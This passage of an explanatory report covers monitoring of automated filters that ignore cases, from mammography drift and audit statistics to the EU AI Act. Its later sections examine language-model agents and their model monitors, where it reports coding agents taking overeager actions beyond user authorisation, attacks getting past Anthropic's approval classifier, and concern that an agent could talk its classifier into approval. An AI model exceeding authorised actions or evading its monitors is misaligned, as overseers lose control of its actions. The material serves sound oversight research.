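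*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but a given input still means the same thing, as when a screening programme starts inviting younger women. In *label shift*, the mix of outcomes changes, as when an infection spreads. In *concept drift*, familiar inputs change meaning, as when attackers start misusing a backup program whose alerts had always been harmless. Concept drift is especially dangerous for a filter because the inputs may look the same as before.

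New equipment can make a threshold wrong even if the model still ranks cases well. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set a mammography model's threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested it on three others. The model still separated cancers from healthy breasts, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. On one make of scanner, Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one) was 0.295 with the original threshold and 0.651 after correction. A simulated software update that sharpened the images also shifted this balance immediately.

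The correction adjusts the new scores until their distribution matches that of the old scores. It needs no diagnoses, and about 250 cases from the new scanner were enough. But matching only makes sense if the new patients are similar to the old ones. If the new scanner serves a clinic with sicker patients, the correction will lower their scores to match the old distribution.

Updates to the filter are easier to notice, but their effects can be hard to see. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, the software from the AITIC trial, on 117,709 Norwegian mammography exams. AITIC cleared exams that Transpara scored from 1 to 7.

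| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams scoring 1 to 7 | 80,136 (68.1%) | 80,483 (68.4%) |
| Cancers found at screening among them | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers among them | 61 | 67 |

The newer version was better overall and removed 22 cancers from the ignored set, but the share of low-scoring exams hardly changed. That share could have been just as steady if the update had added 22 cancers to the set instead. However, eleven cancers found at screening lost the top score with the update, including three that both radiologists had considered suspicious.

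A failed sensor can make conditions look normal. A thermometer stuck at a normal reading will never set off an alarm, and a model may give a blank scan a low score because it contains nothing suspicious.

Filters that keep relearning what is normal can also come to treat an abnormal condition as normal. Suppose an alarm sounds when a machine is 5 degrees hotter than its average over the past 30 days. If the machine warms by 0.1 degrees a day, it stays only about 1.5 degrees above that average, so the alarm is still silent after 200 days, when the machine is 20 degrees hotter than at the start. Carbon Filter's rarity score is based on the past seven days, so a malicious command that runs every day for a week could start to be scored as common.

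The remedy is to keep a fixed baseline as well. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals record what the inputs look like when accepting a model and watch for departures. A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date, but then a person has to decide whether to treat the changed inputs as normal.

### Retraining on unreviewed decisions

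A team that retrains its filter may be tempted to label every ignored case "routine" because nobody objected. In the running example, this would add 40 wrong labels a month, each of which would train the filter to ignore similar cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which training data depend on the model's earlier predictions, and warns that the effects may appear only after long use.

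The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes an experiment with hospital records in which repeated updates could increase false positives while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Full retraining helps if people supplied the old labels, but it can't correct labels that came from the filter.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves a more optimistic result. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on factors that predict outcomes independently of the model, even if the model's influence on outcomes is much stronger. But this requires outcomes that reflect those factors, and a "routine" label that only repeats the filter's decision doesn't.

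The same shortage of labels affects monitoring. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a model that advises doctors against laboratory tests whose results it rates as predictable. If doctors follow the advice, the tests that could prove the model wrong are never run. The proposed correction requires that chance decide which labels remain available, with probabilities that depend only on the model's output. A random audit sample of the cases a filter ignores meets this requirement, so the team should retrain on the sample's labels and leave the other ignored cases unlabelled.

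### Signals to watch

Five signals are cheap enough to check regularly. All of them can change without a rise in misses, and none reveals every rise.

| Signal | Can change without more misses if | Can stay steady despite more misses if |
|---|---|---|
| Share ignored | A harmless source sends more or fewer cases | Important cases enter the ignored set as routine ones leave it |
| Score distribution | The mix of routine cases changes | The new misses score like routine cases |
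| Misses in each audit sample | Chance produces a bad month, or reviewers improve | The rise is small, or reviewers don't recognise the misses |
| Overdue audits | Staff are away | Audits are on time but too small |
| Test cases with known answers | A test file is damaged | The new misses don't resemble the test cases |

The first two signals arrive early because they need no human verdicts. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), teams use input changes as a substitute for late or missing labels, although these changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Conversely, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which studied the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, found that performance figures alone are a poor indicator of whether the inputs have changed.

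Early signals can still be useful before outcomes are known. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent trial of Google's AI at two London screening services. The developers had set the thresholds on images from about 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After about two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The women's diagnoses weren't available yet, so the researchers used these recall rates to reset the thresholds.

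The AI's recall rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%. The target was at most two percentage points above the first reader's rate, which was now 4.7% at both services, so the second service still missed it. Recall rates also don't show how many more cancers the AI misses when the threshold is raised. The original error was towards caution, as the AI flagged too many women. If the scores had drifted downwards, it would have flagged fewer, which managers might have welcomed.

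The radiology societies suggest comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report when nothing better is available. This doesn't work for an ignored scan, because no radiologist has written a report. Only the audit sample and the test cases measure the filter's decisions directly.

An overdue audit should trigger its own alert. If nobody reads the sample, that month's count of misses found will be zero, and a poorly designed dashboard will show the same zero as it would after a clean audit.

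Supervisors can test whether important cases still get through by sending the same set of known cases through the whole system every day and checking that the verdicts stay the same. If the filter normally gives identical answers to identical inputs, a single changed verdict shows that the software, the settings or the path into the system has changed. Because the set never changes, this test can't reveal a new kind of miss.

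Supervisors can instead measure the miss rate with fresh test cases. If they run 50 each month, a filter that misses 10% of such cases will miss ten or more in about 2.5% of months. If its miss rate triples to 30%, it will miss ten or more in 96% of months.

Some misses would not noticeably change any of these signals. Suppose a new kind of attack adds 20 important cases a month, all of which look routine. The share ignored would stay at about 80%, the scores would look normal and none of the planted cases would resemble the new attacks. The audit sample would contain an average of 1.5 misses instead of one, a difference supervisors couldn't distinguish from chance within a few months. A second detector or an eventual report of harm is more likely to expose the problem.

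### An alert rule for the running example

A monthly sample of 2,000 ignored cases should contain one miss on average, but the number varies by chance. If the average is *m*, the probability of finding exactly *k* misses is approximately

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With m = 1, the probabilities for zero to three misses add up to 98.1%, which leaves 1.9% for four or more. A rule that alerts at four therefore gives a false alarm in 1.9% of months, or about once every four and a half years.

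If the false omission rate triples from 0.05% to 0.15%, the average rises to three and the rule fires in 35% of months. Detection then takes about three months on average (1/0.35), by which time the filter will have missed roughly 230 important cases beyond the usual number. About 7% of the time, detection takes more than six months.

Alerting at three misses would cut the average delay to 1.7 months but would cause about one false alarm a year. To detect a change sooner without so many false alarms, supervisors can read more cases or combine evidence from several months.

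A common way to combine months is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions studies that have used it to monitor medical AI. In this example, supervisors could keep a score that starts at zero. Each month they would add the number of misses found and subtract 1.5, without letting the score fall below zero, and they would raise an alert when it reached 3. Two successive months with three misses each would trigger this alert, although neither month alone would trigger the monthly rule.

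| Rule | Reading per month | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate triples | Average delay if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cases, alert at 4 misses | 33 hours | 53 months | 2.8 months | 7.0 months |
| 2,000 cases, cumulative score | 33 hours | 53 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 4,000 cases, alert at 6 misses | 67 hours | 60 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 months |
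| 6,000 cases, alert at 8 misses | 100 hours | 84 months | 1.5 months | 3.9 months |

The cumulative score requires no extra reading, but it detects a sudden tripling only a few days sooner. It helps more with a smaller rise, which seldom produces four misses in one month. Tripling the sample roughly halves the delay in both cases but adds 67 hours of reading every month.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognised only 38%, as the second readers in the breast-screening study did, they would find on average 0.38 misses in the sample in a normal month and 1.14 after a tripling. After the tripling, the rule that alerts at four would trigger in only 3% of months, with an average delay of almost three years. Supervisors should therefore set the trigger from the number of misses that reviewers usually find.

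Supervisors also have to decide how much deterioration matters. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the error rate has exceeded the approved level by more than a set tolerance, which avoids alerts about changes too small to act on. False alarms also accumulate across signals. If supervisors watched ten independent signals, each with a false alarm in 1.9% of months, at least one would go off by chance in about 17% of months.

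### Why an alert may not help

In the autopilot experiment described earlier, a caution light reduced the number of failures that pilots overlooked. But *Predicted Failure Alerting In A Supervisory Control Task* (Gutzwiller, Clegg and colleagues, 2013) found that alerts to *predicted* failures did not consistently help people supervising an automated planner. Some participants had the alerts throughout training, and others only after gaining some experience of the task. The alerts occasionally changed people's decisions but didn't make anyone better at rejecting bad plans.

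One possible reason is that the caution light indicated something definite, and the pilot knew how to respond. Someone who learns that a plan *might* be faulty still has to work out whether it is, perhaps with the same information as before. People may also discount an alert if earlier ones proved wrong, or accept the plan because they have no better one.

Four misses in an audit sample might be due to chance, so they are closer to the planner's alert than to the caution light. An alert about them will be more useful if it includes the four cases, their records and a list of recent changes to the system. It should also trigger a response agreed in advance, so that a busy supervisor doesn't have to decide whether to believe it.

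That action could be to draw a new random sample of 6,000 cases within a week. The new sample will contain six or more misses about 8% of the time if the filter hasn't changed, and 88% of the time if the false omission rate has tripled. Supervisors should judge the new sample by itself. They drew it only after the first one looked bad, so combining the two would exaggerate the problem.

### Responding to different kinds of miss

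Once a second reviewer has confirmed the misses, supervisors can check whether the filter has deteriorated or important cases have become more common. In the running example, the false omission rate triples if the filter starts missing 30% of the 400 important cases instead of 10%, or if the number of important cases rises to 1,200 and the filter still misses 10%. Supervisors can distinguish the two by counting the important cases among those escalated, which would fall from 360 to 280 if the filter had deteriorated and rise to 1,080 if important cases had become more common.

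Next, supervisors can use the records to see what the misses have in common. Suppose three of the four came from one clinic that supplies 5% of the ignored cases. The chance of at least three coming from that clinic by luck is about one in 2,000. If there are 20 clinics of that size, the chance that at least three would come from any one of them is still only about 1%.

| Pattern | First response | Evidence needed to resume |
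|---|---|---|
| Misses come from one source or device | Send that source's cases to people | The repaired source passes test cases and a parallel run |
| Misses began with an update | Restore the previous version and its threshold | The new version passes a parallel run |
| Misses are of one recognisable kind | Send that kind to people | A changed filter catches examples that its developers haven't seen |
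| Misses have nothing in common | Ignore fewer cases, or suspend the filter | A parallel run on all kinds of case |
| One miss could have caused a disaster | Investigate at once, whatever the monthly count | Supervisors know the cause, and the filter catches realistic variations |

Returning one category to human review is often the best first step because it takes relatively little staff time. Reviewing 4,000 ignored cases a month from one clinic would take about 67 hours, compared with more than 1,300 hours for the whole ignored set. This only works if staff can identify the category without relying on the filter's judgement, which is easy for cases from a particular clinic or device but not for "subtle tumours".

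*Rollback*, or going back to an earlier version, makes sense only if the new version caused the problem. If the inputs have changed, the old version may fail too. A rollback must also restore the old threshold, since the same score can mean different things in two versions. In Larsen and colleagues' study, version 1.7 gave the lowest score to 12.2% of exams and version 2.1 to 9.0%.

Supervisors should suspend the filter if they can't confine serious misses to one category, or if the test signal fails and nobody knows why. In the running example, suspending it would require eight or nine extra full-time reviewers. An organisation that has dismissed everyone who used to do this work may be unable to suspend the filter, however bad the evidence is. It therefore needs an agreement for temporary staff, or at least a plan for which cases to review first when it has too few reviewers.

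Whichever response they choose, supervisors also have to reopen cases the filter has already ignored, because fixing the filter does not help the patients in those cases. The log shows when the faulty source or version came into use, and the review should go back to that date. If the clinic's problem began three months earlier, there are 12,000 past cases to review, which would take about 200 hours.

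### Evidence for resuming

A clean monthly sample is weak evidence that a repair worked, because it only just rules out a false omission rate that is still three times too high. A suspension provides much better evidence, because people review everything again and the organisation can run the repaired filter alongside them without acting on its output. One month would include about 400 important cases. If the filter would have missed 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 7% to 13%, a far more precise estimate than an audit sample could provide in the same time.

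Checking a single category takes longer because it contains fewer important cases. If the clinic has 20 important cases a month in that category, the filter would have to catch all of them for three months to show that its miss rate there is below 5%. Planting realistic cases that the developers haven't seen can shorten the wait.

The filter should resume only when it meets the miss rate that the organisation set before the original approval. After a long suspension, managers will want the savings back and may settle for a filter that is only better than it was last month. When the filter resumes, it can start with the lowest-scoring cases, with larger audit samples for the first few months.

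### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that depends on a system's purpose or the product it belongs to. As of December 2026, it doesn't yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

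The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment became law on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

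The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
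- intervene or stop it safely

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to sample ignored cases. A supervisor probably couldn't monitor a filter for unexpected performance without sampling them, but a provider could argue that a dashboard and a stop button are enough. The power to override an output is also of little use for cases that nobody opens.

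The duty to make people aware of over-reliance may not achieve much by itself, because warnings helped little in the mammogram experiments. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance unevenly between the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which will apply from the same dates, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents immediately. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), list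 misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but an incident counts as serious only if it leads to serious harm.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be too short for a breast-screening filter, because the cancers it misses often go undetected for longer.

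## When language models do the sorting or the auditing

Most of the filters described so far score a case or match it to a pattern. A language-model agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, can look up a patient's history before it dismisses a reading, or write and run software for hours. The methods for checking filters still apply to agents but are harder to use. Supervisors often ignore single steps in a long task, and a person who sees one command out of hundreds may be unable to tell whether it does harm. Agents also take far more steps than people can read, so organisations often have another language model audit them, and it may overlook the same things as the first.

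### Automatic approval of a coding agent's actions

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write programs and run commands on their users' computers. By default, they used to ask the user before taking a potentially risky action. Both companies now offer a mode in which a second model approves or blocks such actions instead.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use.

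| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Second model reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Second model denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Second model denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The sandbox is a restricted area where the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Over 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, but they had to deal with only 3 actions. The other 9,997 are an ignored set, and most of them weren't reviewed by a model either. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the reviewing model evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary.

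Rates per action can make an agent look safer than it is. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, a task of 500 actions would include a harmful one about 5% of the time.

The main argument for automatic approval is that people hardly review these requests anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and some of these rules allow any Python program. Like suppression rules in an alarm system, they need owners and expiry dates. The Decoder reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that the share rises with experience.

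Anthropic also tested people directly, through a research vendor that had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran its classifier, the model that approves or blocks actions, on the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the two cells where the classifier and the testers disagreed, and the other two cells can be calculated by subtraction.

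| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

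The table also shows that the two kinds of reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A tester checking everything the classifier let through would have caught 6 of its 116 misses.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company examined only sessions that its safety software had already flagged, and a model graded them for harm. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. If the software flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, these percentages will differ even if the true rates of harm don't.

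### How much the approval models miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports the classifier's misses on real cases. The developers collected 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised, such as deleting remote branches of a code repository after a vague request to clean up.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever the fast check blocked.

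| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it can only add misses because it never examines actions that the fast check allowed. The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

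The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They exclude actions that people approved without ever noticing they were overeager, which is the selective labels problem again. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

The figure also leaves out actions that skip the classifier, such as file edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later in the version history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's, partly because of these edits.

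OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. If it did equally well on real ones, and all seven denials in the snapshot were right, it would have wrongly approved about 0.75 of the 713 actions, or roughly one in 950. Confirming such a low rate would require checking a random sample of nearly 3,000 approved actions and finding no wrong approvals. None of the three company posts reports that people read such a sample.

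Anthropic did follow one good practice by having its repaired classifier tested on attacks the company had never seen. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, shared some attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on other attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks in this second set that the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

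### An agent that sorts patients' readings

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, an agent from the company AnsibleHealth that sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings sent from patients' homes. It looks up the patient's records, then rates each reading as an emergency, urgent, something to monitor, or not an issue. Three of six clinicians graded each of 500 past readings. All three disagreed on 33, which left 467 with a majority verdict.

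| The agent's rating compared with the majority's | Readings | Who examined them again |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 324 | Nobody |
| Too high by two or more levels | 17 | Two physicians and two language models |
| Too high by one level | 88 | Two language models, looking for common patterns |
| Too low | 38 | Nobody, as far as the paper reports |

The researchers didn't treat overratings and underratings equally. The physicians eventually decided that all 17 severe overratings were at least partly justified. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that all the overratings went through this review, but only these 17 of the 105 did. They report no similar review of the 38 underratings, which are the more dangerous errors. Only 19 of the 467 ratings were off by two or more levels, and 17 of those were overratings, so regrading the two severe underratings would have taken very little time.

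The physicians also saw the agent's reasoning and the original grades, which may have influenced them. The clinicians' majority had called 9 of the 17 readings "not an issue", and neither physician agreed with any of those 9 grades. If the physicians were right, the majority overlooked some serious readings. The agent may have overlooked others along with the majority, but nobody checked the cases where the two agreed.

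For 104 readings, a majority of the three graders judged that the reading needed attention within a day. The agent rated 12 of these lower, a miss rate of 11.5% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 19%). Those 12 were among the 323 readings it put in the two lower categories, so its false omission rate was 3.7%. The miss rate rises to 20% if a reading counts as needing attention when at least one of its three graders thought so.

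The agent may still be better than the alternatives. When Kim and colleagues judged each clinician against the other two graders, the clinicians caught 69.5% of the readings that needed attention within a day, and the agent caught 90.9%. Fixed thresholds missed 2 of the 104 but flagged 250 readings, while the agent flagged 144. A rule that adapted to each patient's last 30 days missed 85 because it had come to treat chronically abnormal values as normal.

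Sentinel's ratings also vary from run to run. When the researchers ran it five times on each of 100 readings, it gave the same rating all five times for only 83. Supervisors of such an agent have to run each known test case several times and look for a change in how often the agent gets it right, because a single changed verdict doesn't prove that something broke.

### Findings that nobody reads

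Software that monitors an agent can have its own ignored set. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an unfinished agent for auditing company accounts on invented documents. They ran it 220 times, and planted one error in the documents for 100 of the runs. Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings about the agent's behaviour.

Fixed rules then classed 10,210 findings as marginal and sent them to automated tracking without human review. The other 243 went to people for review, and Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in work. They acknowledge that 220 of the 243 came from a fault in the simulator, which had counted hidden system files as missing documents. The remaining 23 findings were about the agent itself.

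The study gives no evidence that the 10,210 findings were safe to ignore. One monitor produced 10,057 of them, all because the agent read every document as if it were an invoice. This was one of two faults that kept the agent from detecting any of the planted errors. The monitors couldn't reveal the errors either, because their findings followed the same pattern whether or not the documents contained an error. Yet the rules classed every finding about the invoice fault as marginal because they were applied to each finding separately.

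The researchers already knew about the fault. A supervisor who didn't, and who read only the 243 findings, would have seen mostly false reports of missing files and a few indirect signs of trouble. Grouping the findings by cause would have helped, because reading a handful from the largest group would probably have exposed the fault. Boston and colleagues say in their definition of a marginal finding that such findings should be sampled periodically, but they don't report any samples.

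### Auditing under load

An agent can also check its own work, which is easy but may be nearly useless. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which language models decided which patients got hospital beds. The patients in each of the 2,304 pairs were identical except for one irrelevant attribute, such as nationality or religion, so a different outcome within a pair indicated bias. In half the runs, one model assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other half, a separate agent did each job.

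Splitting up the work didn't clearly reduce bias, which appeared in 6.9% of pairs with one agent and 6.1% with several. But agents that audited themselves flagged well under 1% of their decisions on each of five rules, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the difference came from giving the audit to a separate agent rather than from using a different model. Arslan doesn't report how many flags were correct, so the higher rates could include many false alarms.

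Arslan then limited how many decisions the auditors could review. *Coverage* is the share of cases an auditor reviews, and the percentages here appear to count only biased outcomes.

| | Unlimited reviews | Limited, in order of arrival | Limited, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed (coverage) | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Caught | 31 (81.6%) | 18 (56.2%) | 19 (79.2%) |

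(These counts are reconstructed from the published percentages.)

The overloaded auditors caught 18 of the 21 biased outcomes they reviewed, or 86%, so their judgement hadn't got worse. They missed more because they never opened the other 11. A dashboard showing only their accuracy on reviewed cases would not have revealed this.

Reviewing the riskiest decisions first restored most of the coverage without extra capacity. The system moved a decision up the queue if it denied treatment or if the stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. Both are fairly obvious clues to this kind of bias, and the method would probably help less with bias that is harder to spot. The increase in coverage was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the increase in biased outcomes caught was not (p = 0.092). The results come from a single small model.

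Auditing cases in order of risk can also leave those at the bottom of the queue with no chance of being checked, so supervisors should reserve part of the auditor's capacity for cases drawn at random.

### What makes a model auditor reject good work

Agents often attach a *trace* to their answers, an account, accurate or not, of the steps they took. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether a long, confident trace makes a model auditor more likely to accept a faulty recommendation. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. For each faulty recommendation, the auditor's input included a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the trace and whether each customer review named the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgements on 19 tasks.

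The auditors rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations regardless of the trace, but three of the five also rejected more of the good recommendations when the trace contained claims of more checking.

| Auditor | No trace, no names | Trace claiming the most checking, no names | Same trace, with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
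| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Without restaurant names, two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Longer traces apparently gave the susceptible models more claims to doubt. In that condition, about 60% of the reasons auditors gave for wrong rejections were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding names eliminated that reason, but the susceptible models still rejected more good recommendations as the trace became more detailed.

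An auditor's stated confidence may not help identify these false alarms. When qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejected good recommendations, its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100, almost the same as the 94.9 when it correctly accepted them.

False alarms matter far more in an ignored set, where misses are rare, than in this experiment, where half the recommendations were bad. Across the five auditors, the false alarm rate without names was 39% with no trace and 60% with the most detailed traces. In the running example, an auditor with a 39% rate would send about 31,000 of the 80,000 ignored cases back to people to find at most 40 misses. Even a 5% rate, which gemma-3-27b had with names and no trace, would send back about 4,000.

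Anthropic has a different reason for hiding the coding agent's explanations from its classifier. It wants to keep the agent from talking the classifier into approving something. Chen and colleagues found no such persuasion, but their auditors were always shown the evidence of the error, and an auditor that has to find the evidence itself might behave differently. Both concerns are reasons to show the auditor the evidence, labelled with what it describes, and to leave out the sorter's account of its own work.

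### Whether another model has other blind spots

A different model is a useful auditor only if it notices things that the sorter overlooks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

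k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time. Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, so the judges' errors may overlap less on clearer cases.

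Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

A second model can still catch errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found more, but still only 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from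 using two different models. A smaller model from another developer did no better than the original model checking itself.

### A procedure for auditing with a model

Suppose supervisors have a language model audit the 80,000 cases that the filter in the running example ignores each month. They can organise the audit like this:

1. Before the auditor starts, draw 2,000 ignored cases at random for people to read without seeing either model's verdict. If the sorter is an agent, draw whole tasks, so that reviewers can judge each step in context.
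2. Use a different model from the sorter's, and one at least as capable. Give it labelled evidence without the sorter's reasoning, and have people confirm the misses it reports.
3. Report how many cases the auditor reviewed beside how accurate it was on them. Count timeouts and unreadable answers as cases it didn't review.
4. Measure the auditor's own misses by planting important cases among those it reviews. Plant routine cases too, to measure its false alarms.

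When reviewers sample whole tasks, the number of steps overstates how much evidence they have, because errors in the same task tend to occur together. Kohli's formula applies here too. If reviewers read 100 tasks of 20 steps each, and errors within a task have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 steps provide only about as much information as 690 independent steps.

The figures from the audit can be combined as follows:

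misses in the ignored set ≈ confirmed misses / (coverage × share of planted cases caught)

Suppose the auditor reviews a random 60,000 of the 80,000 cases, so its coverage is 75%. It catches 42 of 60 planted cases, or 70%, and people confirm 21 of the misses it reports. The estimated total is 21 / (0.75 × 0.70), or 40 misses. Uncertainty in the 70% alone gives a range of about 35 to 50. If the auditor takes the riskiest cases first, this formula will overestimate the total, because the auditor will have reviewed more than 75% of the misses.

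The formula will underestimate the total if the planted cases are easier to catch than real misses, or if the auditor overlooks the same kinds of case as the sorter. Suppose the ignored set contains another 40 misses a month of a kind that neither model recognises. The auditor's figures would stay the same, but human reviewers who recognised every miss would find about 24 in a year's random samples instead of 12. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so people need to keep reading the random sample even when the auditor's results look good.
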